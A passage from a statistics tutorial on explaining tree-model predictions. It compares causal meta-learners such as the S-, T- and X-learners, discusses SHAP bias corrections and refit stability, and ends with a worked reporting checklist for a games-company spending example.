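The "synthetic control" in the title of Chang's paper differs from the established method of that name for estimating causal effects, so the title is not a reason to think that Chang's method deals with such problems. The established method compares, for example, a state that raised its cigarette tax with a weighted average of states that didn't. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average closely follows the state's smoking rate before the increase. Chang's control is the same model's prediction for the same person with S set to zero. It has no weighted comparison units, and the analyst can't check whether the control and the real person behaved alike before the treatment.

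### The S-learner

For a yes-or-no treatment, researchers who estimate causal effects already use the sub-tree difference under another name. Künzel and colleagues call it the S-learner, where S stands for "single". The analyst trains one model on all the cases, with the treatment W as an ordinary input, and subtracts two predictions:

estimated effect at X = F(X, 1) − F(X, 0)

For a treated case, this equals the sub-tree difference with a reference value of 0. For an untreated case, the reference value is 1 and the sign is reversed. According to *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022), the idea has roots in marketing research and in epidemiology, where it is called g-computation.

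Even under ideal conditions, the result is an average effect for people with the same characteristics, not the effect on one person. Künzel and colleagues show why with an outcome that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. They compare a world where the treatment does nothing with one where it flips the sign of every outcome, so each person's outcome changes by 2. The average effect is zero in both worlds, and the data look the same because nobody's outcome is ever observed both with and without the treatment.

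### Why the estimate shrinks towards zero

Trees that never split on the treatment predict the same outcome with or without it, so they contribute an effect of zero. If only 10% of a forest's trees split on the treatment, and their average estimated effect is 0.22, the forest's estimate is 0.022.

Künzel and colleagues found this problem in data from a randomized experiment in Miami. Canvassers talked with some voters for ten minutes to reduce prejudice against transgender people, and talked with a comparison group about recycling. The original researchers estimated that the conversations about prejudice raised tolerance by 0.22 points, with a standard error of 0.072. The S-learner with a random forest gave a much lower average effect, and almost none of its estimates for individual voters differed significantly from zero.

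To learn why, the researchers grew a forest of 100,000 trees and found that the trees very rarely split on the treatment. The final sample had only 501 people, and the 26 other variables included earlier survey answers that predicted later attitudes very well. If half the people received the treatment, an effect of 0.22 would account for only about 1% of the variance in tolerance, so a split on an earlier answer usually reduces the error more. For the same reason, ignoring the treatment barely reduces the forest's accuracy, so good accuracy is not evidence that the estimated effect is right.

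The bias doesn't always occur. In the Michigan data, which had far more people and only seven main background variables, the S-learner's estimates correlated at 0.99 with those from separate forests for the two groups.

Künzel and colleagues also compared three approaches in six simulations, each repeated 30 times. The T-learner, for "two", trains separate models on treated and untreated cases and subtracts one prediction from the other. The X-learner, which they introduced in this paper, adds a further step, explained below. The researchers ran every approach with random forests and with Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up the predictions of many small trees.

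| Simulation | Share treated | True effect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8 if one variable exceeds 0.1, otherwise 0 | X-learner much better |
| 2 | 50% | Depends on all 20 variables, linearly | T-learner does very well; S-learner often biased towards zero, at little cost |
| 3 | 50% | Depends on two variables, nonlinearly | T- and X-learners do well; forests beat BART |
| 4 | 50% | Zero; the outcome is linear | S-learner does best |
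| 5 | 50% | Zero; the outcome is linear in three separate regions | S-learner does best |
| 6 | Varies with a measured variable | Zero | No approach does significantly worse because of the confounding |

The S-learner did well in simulations 4 and 5 because its estimates tend towards zero and the true effect there was zero. The same tendency made it miss the effect in Miami. Simulation 6 is also less reassuring than it may seem. The model was given the variable that influenced who got the treatment, so the simulation doesn't test the situation of the company that can't measure keenness.

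### Remedies

The T-learner trains a separate model for each group, so it can't leave the treatment out. But the two models share no trees, so no trees cancel when their predictions are subtracted, and the shortcut of the sub-tree difference is lost. The estimates can also vary too much, since any error in either model enters the difference. Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated cases, many untreated ones and a true effect of 1 for everyone. A straight line fits the few treated cases well enough, while the larger untreated group supports a curve with jumps. The difference between the two therefore has jumps, even though the true effect is constant.

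The X-learner begins with the same two models. For each treated player, it subtracts the spending predicted without treatment from the actual spending. For each untreated player, it subtracts the actual spending from the spending predicted with treatment. It then trains a new model for each group to predict these estimated effects, and takes a weighted average of the two models' predictions. In the Miami data, the average of its estimates was close to the experiment's 0.22, and the estimates varied less than the T-learner's.

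Another option is to change where the trees split on the treatment. An ordinary forest can split on it anywhere or not at all, whereas the T-learner in effect always splits on it at the root. A causal forest splits on it just before the leaves, so it compares treated and untreated cases within each final group of similar people.

The R-learner estimates effects from residuals. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) traces the "R" to the Robinson transformation, which subtracts from each outcome and each treatment the value predicted from the other variables. Suppose 75% of a group of similar players get messages. Those players spend 19 dollars on average and the others spend 15, so the group's average is 18. Players with messages spend 1 dollar more than expected and have 0.25 more treatment than expected (1 instead of 0.75). Players without messages spend 3 dollars less and have 0.75 less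 treatment. Dividing the difference in spending by the difference in treatment gives an effect of 4 dollars for both groups. The R-learner finds the effects that best fit such residuals across all the cases. The DR-learner ("doubly robust") also models both the outcome and the probability of treatment.

Bayesian causal forests use separate trees for the treatment effect. The prediction is one sum of trees for spending without the treatment, plus a second sum included only for people who are treated. The analyst can limit the complexity of the effect separately from the rest of the model. Setting the treatment to zero removes the second sum and leaves the first unchanged. Unlike in an ordinary ensemble, deleting the treatment trees therefore gives the same answer as the sub-tree difference.

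None of these remedies helps with an unmeasured common cause. Separate models for keen and less keen players would solve the problem in the earlier example, but the company can only group players by messages. The T-learner would predict 19.6 dollars for one group and 12.4 for the other, so its estimated effect would again be 7.2 dollars.

### Choosing between the methods

Künzel and colleagues found no method that was always best. Their rule of thumb is to use the X-learner unless the effect is probably zero for most people, with BART for small data sets and random forests for larger ones. The X-learner is their own proposal, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. The review *Estimating Individual Treatment Effects using Non-Parametric Regression Models* (2020) predicts that the S-learner will do well if the effect has a simple form, and recommends that researchers choose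 a method based on what they know about the effect's complexity.

The model inside the method also matters. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (2025), which uses data from two large trials, includes twelve combinations of method and model: five T-learners, four S-learners, two X-learners and one DR-learner. Some of the S-learners use logistic regression, which gives everyone the same treatment effect on the log-odds unless the analyst adds treatment interactions. Trees can find these interactions without the analyst adding them, but only if they split on the treatment.

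Real data don't contain the true effects, so an analyst can't make the choice by checking the estimates against them. The 2026 paper on Bayesian causal forests recommends simulations for this reason, but still warns that a single model can fail to account for the treatment.

Künzel and colleagues ran simulations based on the Michigan data, where the letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. None of the methods they tested produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect 95% of the time. They suspect the cause is bias in the estimates. For more than 11% of voters, the X-learner's bias exceeded 15 percentage points.

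### What remains true of the model

A defender of the sub-tree difference can reply that it does not depend on these conditions. In the example with keen players, 7.2 dollars is the wrong estimate of how messages affect spending, but it is exactly what the model adds to its prediction for them.

Suppose the company gives a discount to every player with predicted spending above 15 dollars. A player with 6 messages gets the discount and would lose it with none, whether or not messages affect actual spending. If players find this out, they can send each other messages until they all qualify. The model's prediction would rise by 7.2 dollars for each player who crosses the threshold, without any increase in the company's revenue from sales at the old prices.

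The same reply applies to the forest in the Miami study. Its small differences correctly show that the forest hardly uses the treatment. The evidence that the conversations changed people's attitudes comes from the random assignment of voters to the two groups.

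## Checking and reporting the result

Even as a statement about the model alone, the 8-dollar figure can be wrong if the code contains a mistake, and it can change when the company retrains the model. It makes sense to check the code first, because a coding error would also distort every later check.

### Checking the code

The sum over the trees that split on S must equal the difference between two full predictions. In the example, 6 + 2 = 25 − 17. An analyst should compare the two on a few hundred cases and several reference values. Small discrepancies come from rounding. XGBoost, for example, stores leaf values as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so a discrepancy of 0.00001 dollars is harmless here and one of 0.01 is not. The pattern of the errors often points to the mistake:

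| What the analyst sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every difference for S is off by the same factor | Wrong weights, such as a step size applied twice |
| Every difference is off by the same amount | The starting constant did not cancel |
| Some differences are right and others are off by a large jump | Some cases take the wrong branch at a split |
| The signs agree, but the ratio varies from case to case | One calculation uses log-odds and the other probabilities |
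| The results agree only before early stopping | The list contains trees that the prediction function skips |

Cases often take the wrong branch when a value equals a threshold. Some libraries send a case left only if its value is below the threshold, while others also send it left if the two are equal. If a hand-written loop used the wrong rule, an active player with exactly 2 messages would get 8 from tree 1 instead of 2.

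Next, a variable that no tree uses must get exactly zero, with no allowance for rounding. Suppose the company's data include each player's time zone, but no tree splits on it. If changing the time zone changes the prediction, the code has probably mixed up the columns, or the data preparation uses the time zone to calculate another column. If the model uses every variable, the analyst can test single trees instead. For example, changing S must not change the output of tree 3, which doesn't split on S.

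Mixed-up columns are easy to miss when testing only one case. For the explained player, setting A to 0 by mistake also lowers the prediction from 25 to 17. Testing a player with 6 messages and 3 days would reveal the error, because setting S to 0 lowers that player's prediction by 2, while setting A to 0 leaves it unchanged.

Neither check catches a mistake that affects both calculations. For example, if the software reads a count of zero messages as a missing value, the selected trees and the full model will give the same wrong answer.

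### Adding a variable that is pure noise

Trees sometimes split on variables unrelated to the outcome. The analyst can shuffle a copy of the S column among the players, add it to the training data and train a new model to see how large the resulting differences can get.

With zero as the reference value, the difference for the real S averages 1.70 dollars over the 100 training players from the section on stored counts, because tree 1 contributes 6 dollars for 20 of them and tree 2 contributes 2 dollars for 25. If the differences for the shuffled copy average 0.30 dollars in size, the effect of S on the predictions is clearly more than noise. If they average 1.50 dollars, most of that effect may be noise. Several shuffles are better than one, since a single shuffle can give an unusual result.

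A shuffled copy is a good comparison because it has as many distinct values as S. A tree can split a yes-or-no variable in only one way, but it can split a variable with 20 ordered values in 19 ways, and the training algorithm picks the best. Suppose a useless split has a 5% chance of looking good enough to be chosen. If the 19 splits were independent, the chance that at least one looked good enough would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The true figure is lower because neighboring thresholds divide the cases in nearly the same way, but it is still well above 5%.

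Small leaves make this worse, because a few unusual cases can make a useless split look good. By default, most forest software measures a variable's importance by adding up how much its splits reduce the training error. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) derives an upper limit on this measure's bias that is inversely proportional to the minimum leaf size. In the paper's simulation, SHAP's bias towards noise variables also grew with tree depth.

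Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, linked the bias in SHAP values to "in-bag" data, the cases used to train a tree. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, measured the bias on small simulated data sets of 120 cases. The outcome was yes or no, and the inputs were one continuous variable and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. He trained forests of 400 trees and repeated this 100 times. Inputs with many distinct values got larger SHAP values even when no input affected the outcome. When only the two-category variable mattered, changing the chance of a "yes" from 35% to 65%, the noise variables still distorted the ranking.

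He found the same problem in a forest that predicted who survived the Titanic from age, sex, class and passenger number. For one passenger, passenger number got the second-largest share of the prediction and class got the smallest. Scrambling the passenger numbers barely changed the spread of their SHAP values, which is strong evidence that the numbers carry no information.

### Correcting the bias with held-out data

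Loecher's remedy compares two forests, each trained on half the data. For every case in one half, he calculates SHAP values from the forest that trained on it and from the forest that didn't. The two sets of values rise and fall together if a variable matters, but hardly correlate if it is noise, because the forests split on it in unrelated places. In a simulation with 240 cases, the values from one forest explained 91% of the variance in the other's for the real predictor, and at most 5% for each noise variable.

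He then fits a line through the origin for each variable and multiplies the original SHAP values by the line's slope, which shrinks the values for noise variables towards zero. A single forest can also supply both sets of values, because each tree leaves some cases, called "out-of-bag" cases, out of its training sample.

To test the correction, he simulated 2,000 cases with 50 variables, each with a different number of distinct values. Five of the ten variables with the fewest values affected the outcome. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* later repeated the test and got a different order. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real predictor ranks above a randomly chosen noise variable:

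| Ranking method | Loecher, 100 repetitions | Later study, 5 repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Shrunk SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| SHAP on out-of-bag cases only | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | – |
| Default forest importance | 0.10 | – |

Leaf size may explain part of the discrepancy. Loecher allowed leaves with a single case, while the later study's general protocol required at least five cases per leaf. Larger leaves reduce the bias that needs correcting. Only the out-of-bag version beat ordinary SHAP in both studies, so the evidence for it is more consistent, although five repetitions is a small number.

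A corrected value no longer describes the model. Suppose the slopes are 0.9 for S and A and 0.2 for B. Multiplying the Shapley values of 5, 5 and 4 by these slopes gives 4.5, 4.5 and 0.8, which add up to 9.8. To restore the total of 14, Loecher multiplies all three by the same factor, which gives 6.43, 6.43 and 1.14. But tree 3 adds 4 dollars for this player's purchases, whether or not purchases predict anything in new data.

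Loecher considers the effect a bias only if the analyst wants to learn about relationships in the data, and a true effect if the analyst wants to understand the model. The sub-tree difference therefore needs no correction when it is used to answer the what-if question. An analyst can still compare two forests trained on separate halves of the data. If they give unrelated differences for the same players, the differences mostly reflect chance features of each half.

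### Refitting the model

For a fixed model, the sub-tree difference has no sampling error because it compares two exact predictions. Shapley values can vary with the background sample, and fast versions of TreeSHAP can add rounding errors. A larger background sample or a more careful calculation reduces these errors, but neither addresses the variation between models trained on different samples of players.

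To measure how much the model itself could vary, the analyst trains it again many times on resampled data:

```
repeat R times:
    draw N training players at random, with replacement
    train a new model with the same settings and a new seed
    d = (prediction with S = 6) - (prediction with S = 0),
        keeping A = 7 and B = 3
report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of d
```

Suppose 200 refits of the games company's model give a median of 7.3 dollars, with 90% of the results between 4.1 and 9.9. Such a wide range is plausible with so few players, since the leaves 8 and 2 in tree 1 contain only 20 and 30. If spending within each leaf has a standard deviation of 5 dollars, the difference between the two leaf averages has a standard error of 5 × √(1/20 + 1/30), or about 1.4 dollars, even if the splits don't change. The range shows how sensitive the result is to the sample,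 but it has no proven coverage, unlike the LOCO confidence intervals.

Changing only the seed may not change the model. By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree, so its training has no random step for the seed to affect. Identical results from ten seeds may therefore come from training the same model ten times.

Plotting all the results is useful because the median alone can't show whether they fall into two separate groups. If the data also contain the notification count that always equals S, tree 2 may split on messages in one refit and on notifications in the next. The difference for messages would then switch between 8 and 6 even if the predictions never changed. Changing both columns together would give 8 every time, so their joint difference is the more stable result to report.

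### Leaves with little data

Refitting a large model hundreds of times can take too long. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* proposes a faster calculation that keeps all the splits and varies only the leaf values. It adds a small number of imaginary cases with unknown outcomes to the leaves and finds the lowest and highest possible SHAP values. If n of the N training cases in a leaf are "yes", adding m imaginary cases puts the leaf's value between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m).

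The same idea works for a sub-tree difference. Suppose tree 1 predicted the chance that a player spends anything. Of the 20 active players with more than 2 messages, 16 spend, and of the 30 with 2 or fewer, 6 do, so the difference is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Adding two imaginary players could lower the difference to as little as 0.53, if both land in the smaller leaf and spend nothing, or raise it to as much as 0.62, if both land there and spend. With ten times as many players in each leaf, the range would be about 0.59 to 0.60.

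The researchers illustrate the method with a decision tree that predicts diabetes. For one patient, blood glucose and body mass index had SHAP values of −0.137 and −0.130. With two imaginary cases, their absolute values ranged over 0.133–0.141 and 0.122–0.135, respectively. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show which of the two matters more. Age was clearly third, with a range of 0.053–0.073.

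They also compared the widths of these ranges with the variation over 100 refits on resampled data, using four medical and physics data sets. For each case, they checked whether the variables with the widest ranges also had the attributions that varied most between refits. The average rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.92 for random forests, but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. One likely reason is that a single tree's splits can change completely with a new sample, which the method doesn't account for. For a forest, the ranges are a useful guide to which attributions are fragile. But a rank correlation doesn't show whether the ranges have the right width, so the ranges can't replace the spread over refits.

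### Accurate models that disagree

Refitting keeps the type of model the same, but the company could have chosen another type that predicts about as well. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, then compared their SHAP rankings for test cases that all five models put in the same class. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

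The disagreements often involved the variables that users care about most. The two models' three top-ranked variables differed in 76.8% of the comparisons. For criminal defendants whom both models classed as high-risk, prior convictions had the largest share in XGBoost, while age had the largest share in the logistic regression.

These models agree only on the class, although Thackshanaramana describes their predictions as identical. One model might put a defendant's risk at 51% and another at 99%, so some of the disagreement in the explanations may reflect different risk estimates. Unlike trees, logistic regression also can't capture interactions unless the modeler adds them.

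In a second experiment, the study trained XGBoost on the same data with different seeds and found perfect agreement between the rankings. The paper concludes that variation in training explains none of the gap. This is weak evidence because the study used XGBoost's default settings, under which changing the seed doesn't change the model. Resampling the training data would have been a better test.

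A separate experiment supports the distinction between explanation error and model uncertainty. Running TreeSHAP ten times on the same model and input gave the same result each time. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, had a variance of 0.007, while the variance between models was 0.145.

An analyst can make the same comparison for a sub-tree difference without SHAP, by setting S to 0 and predicting again. This works for any model, so the company can report the result for each accurate model it considered. If XGBoost gives 8 dollars and an equally accurate neural network gives 1, the data probably contain little information about players like this one but with no messages.

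### Stable rankings and what they leave open

Rankings averaged over many cases can be far more stable than the results above suggest. Padi and colleagues trained XGBoost in 15 runs on each of two data sets of student answers, the larger with 2.6 million. The average rank correlation between runs with the same base seed was at least 0.99.

The 15 runs were not fully independent, because they used only seven different divisions of the students. The researchers set both sampling fractions to 1, so the seed affected the model only through the choice of students for training. They made that choice using the base seed plus the run's number, so some runs shared a division. They also point out that they didn't test whether the explanation a teacher would see, the one for a single student, is stable.

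The researchers then removed the highest-ranked variables, trained new models without them and measured the loss of accuracy, which took 2,700 refits. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

| Variables removed, out of 13 | AUC, larger data set | AUC, smaller data set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.786 |
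| Five at random | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| Top five by TreeSHAP | 0.647 | 0.693 |
| Top five by XGBoost's split gain | 0.647 | 0.693 |
| Top five by permutation importance | 0.668 | 0.705 |

All three rankings did much better than chance, so the test gives little reason to prefer SHAP to simpler measures. The test was useful for finding mistakes in the data, though. An early version of the skill-difficulty variable accidentally revealed each training answer, and it accounted for about 36% of the model's total importance. Accuracy on new students fell to about 0.63, and the removal test failed until the researchers fixed the variable.

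Duplicated rows caused another leak by letting a student's recent accuracy include the answer to be predicted. Recent accuracy ranked first of the 13 variables before the researchers removed the duplicates and fifth afterwards. A surprisingly large attribution is therefore a good reason to check how the variable was built.

### Why perturbation tests can be circular

Researchers call an attribution faithful if the variables it ranks highly really drive the model's output. A common test perturbs those variables at random and measures how far the prediction moves. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, use the average squared change:

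gap(K) = average of [F(x′) − F(x)]², where x′ is x with the variables in K perturbed.

The gap can be calculated exactly for a tree ensemble. A case reaches a leaf only if each variable falls within a certain range, so the probability of reaching any pair of leaves can be calculated from the distribution of the perturbations. The calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Random sampling for the same amount of time estimated the gap with errors of about 6–16% for single trees but 1–2% for models with up to 40 trees, so sampling may be good enough for large models.

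Gajewski and colleagues add random noise to the actual values, but the formula also works with values drawn from other players. Using the 100 training players, the gap for each variable is:

| Variable perturbed | Possible changes in the prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| S | 8 dollars for 70 players' values, 2 for 5, none for 25 | 0.70 × 64 + 0.05 × 4 = 45 |
| A | 8 dollars for 50 players' values, none for 50 | 0.50 × 64 = 32 |
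| B | 4 dollars for 50 players' values, none for 50 | 0.50 × 16 = 8 |

For a single variable, the gap is the average squared sub-tree difference over the possible reference values. A ranking based on sub-tree differences will therefore tend to score well on this test. A good score isn't independent evidence for the ranking, because the test and the ranking are nearly the same calculation.

In Gajewski and colleagues' experiments, whether their ranking beat SHAP's depended on the test. They built their ranking by repeatedly adding the variable that increased the gap most, and compared it with a SHAP ranking on data about wine, house prices and Parkinson's disease. In the larger models, the two rankings agreed on the most important variable in only 13–57% of cases. The new ranking beat SHAP on the gap in almost every setting, as the researchers expected. SHAP did better when they removed variables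 and retrained the models. When they randomized variables without retraining, the rankings did about equally well on two data sets, and the new one did better on house prices with smaller perturbations.

Retraining isn't a neutral test either, because it favors methods that measure whether a model needs a variable rather than whether the existing model uses it. The right test depends on the question. For the what-if question, the two full predictions already show what the model does, so a faithfulness score adds nothing.

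### A completed report

The table gives a full report for the explained player, alongside the related items in the ten-point checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026. The refit and noise-column results are the invented ones from above.

| Entry | Report for the example | Checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Model and output scale | Sum of three trees plus a constant of 10, trained on 100 players; predicts next month's spending in dollars | 1: model and output |
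| Explained input | S = 6, A = 7, B = 3; prediction of 25 dollars | 1: model and output |
| Variable changed | Number of messages, a single column; signed difference | 2: variables and display |
| Reference value | S = 0, stored as a zero and not as missing | 3: baseline |
| Other variables | A and B stay at 7 and 3 | 4 and 5: meaning of absence, choice of coalitions |
| Difference | 25 − 17 = +8 dollars | – |
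| Trees used | Trees 1 and 2 of 3, contributing 6 and 2 dollars; the sum matches two full predictions | – |
| Interaction share | 6 of the 8 dollars (75%) arise only because the player has more than 5 days | – |
| Properties | Zero for unused variables; differences for several variables need not add up to a total | 6: axioms |
| Error for this model | None beyond rounding; no sampling | 7: approximation and seeds |
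| Noise column | Average difference of 0.30 dollars, compared with 1.70 for S | 8: sanity checks |
| Spread over refits | Median of 7.3 dollars; 90% between 4.1 and 9.9, from 200 resampled training sets | 9: faithfulness or stability |
| Support in the data | 30 of the 100 training players were active with at most 2 messages | 10: known failure modes |
| Causal claim | None | 10: known failure modes |

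The checklist covers attribution methods for all kinds of models, so it has no item for the trees used. It also has no separate item for interactions, but the 75% figure is essential here. Without it, a reader might expect the model to add 8 dollars for an inactive player's messages too, when it adds only 2.

The spread over refits should also be reported separately. Sarpong and Commey's seventh item covers seeds and uncertainty, but its stated purpose is to make sampled attributions reproducible. Their ninth can be met with either a faithfulness or a stability measure. Researchers could therefore complete all ten items without training a second model, and readers wouldn't learn that another sample of players might have given 4 dollars instead of 8.

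Sarpong and Commey include causal misreadings among the known failures of attribution methods, such as the claim that raising a variable by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. A reader of the games company's report could make the same mistake by dividing 8 dollars by 6 messages and concluding that each message adds 1.33 dollars, when a seventh message adds nothing in the model.
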